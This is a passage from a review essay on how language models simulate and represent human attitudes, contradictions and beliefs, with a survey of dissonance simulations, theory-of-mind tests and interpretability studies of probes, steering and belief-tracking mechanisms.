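The full agents' enjoyment ratings were now in the right order, although even the $1 group found the task slightly unpleasant. The new rule nearly determines this result, because if $1 isn't an appropriate amount, an agent that has done the task must either find it meaningful or admit that it wasn't worth doing. The ratings for learning fit this explanation. They were highest among the agents paid $1, whereas people paid $1 enjoyed the task more without thinking they had learned more from it.

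However, the rule alone didn't produce the effect, which appeared only in the versions that reflected on themselves. The basic agents had the same rule but hardly distinguished between the payments.

### Agents that resolved the conflict

In April 2026 Matyas and colleagues went further and wrote each theory as a series of steps for a model to follow. They used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, another model from 2024. The Festinger agent summarises its situation, lists three attitudes and three beliefs relevant to it, and checks whether any of these conflict with each other or with what it has done. If they do, the prompt includes a statement that the conflict is causing discomfort. The model then proposes three ways to reduce the discomfort and picks one, which the program stores in the agent's memory.

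One simulated participant, Priya, found the pegs boring but had agreed to tell Bob the opposite for $5. The researchers had raised the payments to $5 and $200 to suit present-day prices. Priya could decide that $5 was fair, that helping a stressed experimenter mattered more than money, or that she would exaggerate how much she had enjoyed herself. The model chose the first option. This relieves the conflict without changing her opinion of the pegs, whereas Festinger's theory requires people to change their minds about the task.

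The Aronson agent checks only for conflicts that threaten its self-image. The Bem agent identifies what kind of person it is and what kind of situation it is in, then predicts what such a person would do there, without checking for conflicts. A minimal agent has none of these steps. The table gives average enjoyment ratings from 50 simulations per condition.

| Payment | People, 1959 | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent | Minimal agent |
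|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Large | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| None | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

The agents based on the three theories all gave higher ratings for the small payment than for the large one, while the minimal agent did not. The theory agents matched the human results less well on a second question, about willingness to take part in a similar study. In the 1959 experiment, the $1 group averaged 1.20 on this question and the $20 group averaged −0.25. Among the theory agents, only Festinger's kept this order, averaging 0.44 for $1 and 0.26 for $20. The minimal agent showed a larger gap in the same direction, with averages of 0.83 and 0.32.

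### How much the designers built in

Much of the Festinger agent's result was already in its instructions. The prompt stated that an act isn't dissonant if a significant external reward compels it, which is the theory's prediction about the well-paid group. When the model chose how to resolve a conflict, another prompt stated that people tend to rationalise what they have done. The researchers also wrote the agreement to lie into the agents' memories instead of letting them decide, and added the opinion that $5 was very little and $200 very generous.

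Matyas and colleagues made many such adjustments because earlier versions had failed. Some agents treated the peg-turning as meditation or as an exercise in concentration, so it didn't bore them. Others lied out of kindness to the stressed experimenter, and the payment made no difference. The researchers kept adjusting until every theory reproduced the known effects. They are open about this tuning, regard it as part of their method, and claim only that the steps are sufficient to produce the human pattern.

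Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether Gemma 2 could have predicted the 1959 result. The failures are more informative, because the model readily generated reasons why someone might do a dull job for little money but didn't produce the effect of lying for a small sum without help. Those reasons may also be good. Neither team repeated the experiment with people, so we don't know how many volunteers today would find the peg task soothing.

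The Bem agent is the best evidence that a model can produce the effect without being told to, because its three questions don't mention rewards or rationalising. It also did well in a simulation of a 1975 experiment in which participants waited to eat a dead earthworm and were then unexpectedly allowed to measure it instead. In the original study, 80% of people ate the worm anyway, compared with 86% of the Bem agents and none of the minimal agents in the simulation. But the Bem agent ran in settings that the researchers had adjusted in the same way. In early versions of the worm experiment, agents had objected on grounds of animal welfare and research ethics.

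### Stated views and conduct in conversation

LaPiere's hotel study showed that people can act differently from how they answer a questionnaire. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the same is true of simulated people. Each agent had an age, gender, region and level of education, and the researchers told some to take a side. A short survey measured each agent's opinion on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and how easily others could change its mind. The researchers then paired the agents for a conversation, and another language model rated their agreement from 1 to 5.

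The simplest predictions held for most of the nine models, which came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and had 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. With the largest Gemma model, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical opinions to 1.90 for pairs at opposite extremes. Pairs who were more open-minded also agreed more.

The finer predictions mostly failed, and no more than one of the nine models passed any of the four tests. Pairs of agents that strongly liked something averaged about 4.8 for agreement, but pairs that strongly disliked it averaged only 2.6. Telling both agents to take a side raised agreement even between opponents. Among pairs at opposite extremes, the least open-minded pairs agreed the most.

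Preference training tends to reward an agreeable manner, which could explain why opponents agreed too much, but not why agents with a shared dislike agreed so little. One of those agents may have drifted into defending the thing they both disliked, or the judge may have mistaken their shared rejection of a statement for disagreement with each other.

Mooney and colleagues compared the models' behaviour with psychological theories, not with pairs of people holding the same conversations. Stubborn people with opposite views may also agree politely to get through a chat with a stranger. The study therefore shows that these small models depart from the theories, but they may still behave as people would.

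These results don't necessarily contradict those of Li and Ji, whose models tied actions too closely to attitudes, because the tasks differed. Their models predicted both attitudes and actions as numbers on a scale, where the stated attitude is an obvious guide to the action. In a conversation, a model may follow the partner's last remark instead.

### Condemning one's own reasoning

People can also contradict themselves in how they judge others. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2019) found that people used a person's sex to estimate whether that person was a doctor, but condemned someone else for doing the same. In September 2026, Vitali and Banaji repeated the work with GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*.

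In the first task, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the probability that the man is the doctor. It then learns that he (or, in other sessions, she) recently performed surgery, and revises the estimate. It also estimates what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. These figures determine what the revised estimate should be:

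P(doctor | surgery) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × n)

Here p is the first estimate of the probability that the person is a doctor, and d and n are the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery. GPT-4o typically gave the man a p of about 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for the woman. If half of doctors and 2% of nurses performed surgery, learning that the person had performed surgery would raise the probability of being a doctor to 98.5% for the man and 90.2% for the woman.

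In the second task, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The main experiment combined both tasks in one session, separated by unrelated questions. The first task used a pilot and a flight attendant, and the second used the doctor. Both models revised their estimates in roughly the right way, then rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were all 2, and Claude's were all 1.

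Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the label is only partly fair, given the models' own estimates. In at least 99% of sessions on the hospital task, the models said that no nurses perform surgery. If so, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are each 100% likely to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. People thought that some nurses do perform surgery, so by their estimates Person X is right.

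The models' reaction is still hard to defend. Someone who gets this wrong hardly deserves the lowest possible rating for intelligence, and the models themselves didn't always revise their estimates to 100%, even though their own figures required it. In a cleaner test, Person X would be told nothing about surgery. The claim that the man is more likely to be the doctor would then match what both models said at the start of the hospital task.

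The models were also far more uniform than people. When Vitali and Banaji used the doctor scenario alone, 28% of people and 99.5% of Claude's answers gave the lowest rating on all four scales. GPT-4o did so only 9% of the time, but its average ratings varied much less than people's (a standard deviation of 0.33, against 1.41). People were more lenient when Person X made the same kind of claim about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, but the models gave harsh ratings in every case.

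In another version, participants could give Person X up to 30 cents. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who said the two were equally likely. GPT-4o gave about the same to both, so its harsh ratings hardly affected how much it gave.

The models answered as themselves throughout, so the study doesn't show whether they could predict that a person would condemn Person X.

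### Nonsense with a point

In one joke, a speaker professes great admiration for Che Guevara's stand against capitalism, "so I bought all his merchandise". The sentence is grammatical, and someone could say it in earnest. To get the joke, the reader has to know that Guevara fought capitalism, see that buying souvenirs supports what he fought, and notice that "so" presents the purchase as a tribute. The speaker seems unaware of the contradiction, but the writer is mocking people whose politics go no further than buying merchandise. A model that doesn't distinguish the writer from the speaker will read the sentence as praise for Guevara or as mere confusion.

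Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, call such text Drivelology, or "nonsense with depth". They collected 600 examples in six languages, along with 600 proverbs, quotations and pieces of pure nonsense for comparison. They used these in four tasks:

- say whether a text is Drivelology
- label the techniques it uses, such as paradox, wordplay or misdirection
- explain its underlying meaning in writing
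- pick the right explanation from five options, or from a harder set that includes "none of the above"

The table shows scores for five of the seven models in the main comparison. Guessing would score 50% on detection and 20% on the easier choice. GPT-4.1 graded the written explanations from 1 to 5.

| Model | Detection | Easier choice | Harder choice | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
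| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 81.9% | 4.7% | 2.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.9% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 77.6% | 1.9% | 2.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0% | 83.2% | 26.8% | 2.64 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.7% | 86.8% | 15.5% | 3.59 |

"None of the above" was probably the right answer in most of the harder questions, since one extra option could hardly lower a score from 77.6% to 1.9% if the right explanation were still on the list. If so, these questions test whether a model will reject several plausible explanations, rather than whether it understands the joke. Scores on them rose sharply with model size, from 6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to about 46% for one with 14 billion.

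Wang and colleagues describe three types of error. Models mistook Drivelology for shallow nonsense, gave incoherent reasons for their answers, or missed what the text implied. The researchers don't count how often each error occurred. The best score for labelling was 55 out of 100, but labelling mistakes are harder to judge because a text can use several techniques and the human annotators also disagreed about some texts. In one example, Meng Po, who serves the soup of forgetfulness in Chinese folklore, asks those who have forgotten their names to follow her. DeepSeek V3 classed this as a joke that depends on cultural knowledge and Claude 3.5 Haiku as a paradox, and both readings seem fair.

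When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write Drivelology, it produced lines such as "I bought a one-way ticket with unlimited uses", which contradict themselves without making a point. When the prompt included examples, only one of 20 attempts met all the researchers' requirements. They couldn't afford to test stronger models such as GPT-5, and the models they tested are now well behind the best.

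### Lies, irony and double bluff

The Strange Stories, published by the psychologist Francesca Happé in 1994, are short tales about lies, irony, double bluff and other cases where people don't simply say what they mean. In one, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks him where his side's tanks are. His captors expect him to lie, but he truthfully answers, "They are in the mountains." The reader has to explain why he says this.

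An answer earns two points if it says that the captors won't believe the prisoner and will search elsewhere. It earns one point if it says only that he wants to save the tanks or mislead the enemy, and none if it says, for example, that he was scared. In this story, unlike the false-belief stories, the prisoner uses other people's expectations about him to create the false belief.

Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, compared 30 university students with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3. They used eight stories about mental states and 26 about animals or physical events. GPT-4o did as well as the students overall, and both averaged at least 1.84 out of 2 on the mental-state stories. The other four did worse than the students. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so even an older model could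 handle these stories.

The stories may have been in the models' training data, but Babarczy and colleagues also tested altered versions. In one set they removed helpful clues, such as the statement that the prisoner will certainly lie. This lowered the three small models' scores much more than people's, while GPT-4o and the students showed no reliable drop. Irrelevant details, such as the prisoner's concussion, made the students' answers worse but did not reliably worsen GPT-4o's. The researchers analysed the mental-state stories as one group, so GPT-4o's high average doesn't show whether irony, for instance, was harder for it than lying.

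### Missing a contradiction or misreading it

Models sometimes miss a contradiction and sometimes notice it but explain it badly, and which one happens seems to depend on how far apart the conflicting parts are. When the parts are side by side, models are often worse at explaining the contradiction than at noticing it. The agents in the boring-task simulation wrote that they had contradicted themselves, then predicted the wrong feelings about it. Models given the Drivelology texts usually picked the right explanation from a list of five but wrote mediocre ones of their own. Some models still missed the contradiction altogether, and even DeepSeek V3 misclassified 18% of the texts.

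Models are more likely to overlook a contradiction when a story spreads it over several sentences. Mooney and colleagues cite a 2026 study by de Langis and colleagues, *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, which found that models often miss characters who act against their stated traits. A model that misses the cheeseburger will keep predicting vegetarian meals for Mary, and even a model that detects the conflict still has to infer whether she has lapsed, lied about her diet or ordered for a friend.

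Scoring the double-bluff story could separate the two kinds of failure. An answer that the prisoner wants to mislead his captors recognises the deception but doesn't explain how telling the truth achieves it, while an answer that he was scared misses the deception. Averaging the scores hides this difference, because a model that always scores one point has the same average as one that scores two points half the time and none the other half.

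## Evidence from inside the network

If a model wrongly predicts that Mary will report the mouldy chips, it may never have worked out that she hasn't seen the mould, or it may have worked this out and then failed to use it. Both failures produce the same answer, but they might look different in the numbers the model computes along the way. Researchers need access to those numbers to check, so most of the studies below use open-weight models. Many of these models date from 2024 and are much smaller than the best commercial ones.

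### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the model's activity at that token, and updates the list in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The list for the last word of a question about a story can therefore contain information about a character from the start of the story. Each layer also contains neurons, which become active when certain patterns appear in the list.

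A probe is a small program that reads a property from this activity. To build one for beliefs, researchers run the model on many stories, record the activity x at the last token, and label each recording with the right answer. They then look for the weights w and the constant b that make this formula fit the labels best:

P(the character believes the statement) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here w · x means multiplying each number in the list by its weight and adding the results. If the probe also works on new stories, the activity contains information about what the character believes.

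A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use, in which case removing that information wouldn't change the model's output. For example, in stories where someone leaves the room, a probe might pick up traces of the word "leaves" even if the model never works out what that person missed.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information, by changing the activity while the model runs and observing the answer. Researchers can replace the activity with a recording from a different story. They can also steer the model, which means pushing its activity in a chosen direction d with a strength α:

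new activity = x + α × d

They usually compare this with a random push of the same size, because any large disturbance might change an answer.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that reading an agent's internal activity worked much better than steering it. A program that read the activity predicted how firmly the agent had settled on its next action, with a correlation of 0.77. But pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular action made the agent switch to that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random push. Replacing the activity at 12 tokens with a recording from a moment when the agent preferred another action produced that action in 20.8% of cases. The activity therefore had some influence on the choice, but the single direction didn't capture it.

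Reports of successful steering can also overstate its effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that steering can make one answer more likely relative to another without changing which one the model gives.

### What Noor believes and what is in the pitcher

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on Mistral 7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then replaces with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the main character would believe it.

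Many attention heads carried information about whether a statement was true. Most carried none about whether Noor believed it, but probes read Noor's belief with over 80% accuracy from a group of heads in the middle layers. Some heads carried both kinds of information, so a single probe could classify a statement by whether it was true and whether Noor believed it.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed these heads in the direction for "Noor believes this, and it is false". Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while a push in a random direction left it at 33%. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories in which Mistral got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so the push did more than make it treat everyone as mistaken.

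By contrast, the second model, DeepSeek 7B, became more accurate on false beliefs (from 47% to 74%) but less accurate on true beliefs (from 73% to 63%), and the share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The push seems mainly to have replaced one kind of error with another. Both models are now very old, and later studies have traced how stronger models arrive at a belief.

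### How a model looks up a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It mainly studies how Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, handles simple stories. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must answer with what one of them believes a container holds, or with "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing.

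The researchers propose that the model labels things by their order in the story and later uses these labels to look them up:

1. It labels Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first container and beer as the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee get the labels for second.
2. It copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", and those for Carla and the cup to "coffee". This binds each character, container and drink together.
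3. When the question asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the model brings the labels for Carla and the cup to the end of the prompt. It looks back for the drink with matching labels and retrieves the label "second drink".
4. It looks back again for the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. It is like finding a book's shelf number in a library catalogue and then using the number to fetch the book.

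An intervention supports the last two steps. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the same question has the answer "tea". They recorded the activity at the end of this prompt and copied it into the model while it processed the original story. If the activity already contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is incorrect for both stories.

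The model answered "beer" when the researchers copied activity from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" in all 80 test cases when they copied it from any layer after 56. The model apparently represents the order label first and retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56. The "beer" answers are much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because they would be strange unless the model was using something like an order label.

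To test the binding step, they gave the model the original story with its two sentences swapped. They then copied the activity at "beer" and "coffee" from this version to the same words in the original. The drinks stayed the same, but "beer" now carried the labels for the second character and container. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably when the activity was copied in layers 33 to 38.

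Some stories added a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model seems to attach another label to that sentence and look it up when it processes the question. The researchers copied activity from a story in which the character could see the other into one in which the character couldn't. Copying it at the added sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Copying it at the question worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, copying at either place alone failed but copying at both worked, as one would expect if the lookup needs matching labels in both places. Prakash and colleagues think the lookup retrieves the label of the character being watched, but this is less certain.

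The same steps appeared in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. All three models scored between 88% and 97% accuracy on the task. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 72%, and only 31% when the story said who could see whom.

The account covers a narrow range of cases. The prompt told the models that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, so they were partly following a stated rule. When the researchers added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models could consistently handle stories about who saw whom. Llama 3 70B seemed to use similar steps on the more natural stories from Zhu and colleagues, but it stored the labels in different parts of its activity. A probe trained on one kind of story might therefore fail on the other, even if the model solves both the same way.

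### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

Order labels are not specific to minds. In November 2026, Sahin, Webb and Frankland tested whether Qwen2.5 14B uses the same components for beliefs as for other things that can go out of date (*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, 2026).

The researchers gave the model three kinds of problem. In the first, Alice sees where something is, looks away, and doesn't see it move. In the second, a photograph shows where something was before it moved. In the third, a Python program copies a list and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old values. Each problem had a matching version in which nothing went out of date. For example, Alice keeps watching, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it, so any change appears under both names.

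The researchers took the model's 1,920 attention heads one at a time, replaced each head's output with its output from a different version of the problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. Heads in layers 29 to 35 mattered most when the versions differed in whether Alice's belief was out of date. Heads in layers 36 to 46 mattered most when the versions differed only in the right answer. When both changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98 across the heads. Changing the signal about outdatedness also switched the later heads' attention between the old location and the current one, so this signal directs attention, as the labels do in the lookback account.

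Much the same heads detected outdated information in all three kinds of problem. The pattern of effects for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for Python. On belief stories, steering the model with a direction calculated from photographs moved its answers slightly further than steering with one calculated from beliefs. The belief direction transferred less well to the other problems, with 68% of the photograph direction's effect on photographs and 36% of the Python direction's effect on Python. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

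People may solve these problems differently from language models. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the right temporoparietal junction, a region of the brain, responded more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though other researchers question how specialised the region is. A general method that also works for photographs and lists is enough to identify where Maya thinks her keys are. Predicting what she does next also depends on what she wants, and desires have no counterpart in photographs or lists.

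A model that represents both a fact and a person's belief about it must still answer with whichever one the question is about. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system for finding mechanisms inside models. The system identified separate attention heads for a model's own knowledge and for beliefs the model attributes to others. In one example, the model was told that a speaker wrongly believes hydrogen has atomic number 3, then asked what the speaker thinks the number is. It answered 1, the true number. When the system strengthened the heads for attributed beliefs, the answer changed to 3. This may help explain why some models failed to confirm that users held the false beliefs they had just stated. Those models could have represented the belief but answered with the fact instead.

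### False, unlikely and impossible

Inconsistent behaviour is always possible, though often unlikely. Daniel may well leave for work in the rain without his umbrella, but he can't take an umbrella from home if it is at the office. A model that represented both events as just "wrong" would underestimate the probability of ordinary lapses.

Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a study of how GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 process commonplace, improbable and impossible events. The researchers compared each model's activity on pairs of sentences from different categories to see how well the model distinguished the categories. According to the university, the results show that models understand the real world on a basic level.

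An exploratory study from August 2026 examined a related distinction in one small model, Gemma 3 4B, between ordinary falsehoods and statements that could not possibly be true. When asked to classify statements, the model called 12 of 15 ordinary falsehoods contradictions, but its internal activity distinguished the two categories. A probe for truth scored impossible statements as less true than true ones in 93% of pairs, but as less true than ordinary falsehoods in only 20%. A separate probe for impossibility perfectly distinguished impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods on topics absent from its training data. The directions for falsehood and impossibility were nearly at right angles, so the model does not represent impossibility simply as extreme falsehood.

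The model's activity therefore contained a distinction that its answers didn't show. But the study used only 85 prompts and 15 topics, and it didn't change the activity to see whether the model ever uses the distinction. The statements also weren't about people acting out of character.

### Neurons for a trait on a topic

*Beyond Static Personas* comes closer to studying context-dependent behaviour, and presents its results as evidence that models have human-like situation–behaviour patterns. The researchers instructed Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B to answer questions with opposite personalities, such as extraverted and introverted. They sorted the questions into 30 topics and recorded how often each neuron was active.

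Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of the tokens in extraverted answers about dating and 25% of the tokens in introverted answers. The difference is 15 percentage points, above the study's threshold of 10, so the neuron counts as an extraversion neuron for dating. If the figures for history are 30% and 27%, it doesn't count as one for history.

The patterns of active neurons differed a lot between topics. On a simplified map of the activity, two topics for the same trait could be as far apart as two different traits, and related topics tended to be close together. In a second analysis, questions on the same topic formed clear clusters, but some clustering is expected because the method uses the view of the data that best separates the topics. The neurons may also respond partly to the topic itself, since a model's activity would presumably differ between fashion and philosophy whatever personality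 it was imitating.

The researchers then used the neurons to steer the model's answers. For each new question, their method finds the most similar topics and strengthens the neurons associated with the desired trait on those topics. GPT-4o scored out of 10 how strongly the answers showed the trait. On an existing test, Llama 3 8B averaged 9.59 with this method, 9.43 with the best alternatives that needed no training, and 9.61 with fine-tuning. Five human judges ranked the method's answers first 35% of the time, compared with 29% for the best prompt.

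These gains are small, and the test favours consistency, which is the wrong goal for imitating a person whose behaviour varies. The researchers count lower variance in the trait scores as an improvement, so the ideal model would be equally extraverted on every question. Some variation remained after steering. For instance, answers about history and nostalgia showed unusually little neuroticism, perhaps because factual questions invite calm answers. But the method would still tend to weaken a person's if-then pattern.

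The 30 topics also vary only the subject of conversation, not who is listening. To study the man who is loud with friends and silent at work, researchers could keep the topic the same and change the audience. They could record the model's activity as it reads that he is in a meeting, then copy that activity into the model as it reads a story where he is at a party. If the model represents his pattern, it should now predict that he will be silent. The same change should not affect its prediction for a colleague described as loud everywhere. If the model predicted silence for both men, it would have learned only that people are quieter in meetings.

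### From a represented belief to an act

Zhu and colleagues also asked their models what the character would do next. Before steering, Mistral was about equally bad at stating the character's false beliefs (33% correct) and predicting the actions that follow from them (30%). Steering raised its accuracy to 66% on beliefs but only 41% on actions, which widened the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind from 3 to 25 percentage points.

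A direction found with belief questions raised accuracy on acts to 40%, almost as much as a direction found with acts did. In inverse modelling, the same direction raised accuracy on false beliefs from 22% to 38% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 91% to 73%. The model seems to use some of the same information for all three tasks, but predicting an act must require something more, such as connecting the belief with what Noor is trying to do.

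*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) studied desires and intentions as well as beliefs in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In one example, a model negotiates with a partner over food, water and firewood. When asked what the partner wants, it correctly answers firewood, but it offers water when told only to negotiate. It makes a suitable offer when prompted to consider the partner's state of mind.

To find where a model stores information about speakers' mental states, Li and colleagues ran two copies of it. The first copy read the conversation, and the second received the first copy's activity from a single layer and answered questions about the speakers. Accuracy was highest with activity from the earliest layers. For Llama, accuracy on questions about what the first speaker wanted was about 41% with layer 2 and 2% with layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers hold most of the information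 about mental states. A simpler explanation is that early activity is still close to the original words, so the second copy could read the conversation almost directly and do the reasoning itself. The first copy may also hold the answer in its later layers, in a form the second copy can't read.

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues trained the early layers of the first copy until the second could answer questions about the speakers' states of mind more accurately. They then gave the improved activity to the second copy, which they had not trained, and had it write the next line of a negotiation or an appeal. They report that this made the dialogue considerably better. Better information about a partner can therefore improve what a model does, even without a reminder to consider the partner. The training may also have made other useful information in the conversation easier to read,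 which could account for some of the improvement.

These results make it plausible that a model can represent Mary's ignorance and still predict that she will report the mould. They don't show that this happened in the SimpleToM tests. To test that, researchers would need to find a representation of her belief in the internal activity of a model that mispredicts her action, then strengthen that representation and see whether the model now predicts that she pays. GPT-5 made such mistakes, but its internal activity isn't public, so only OpenAI could run that experiment on it.
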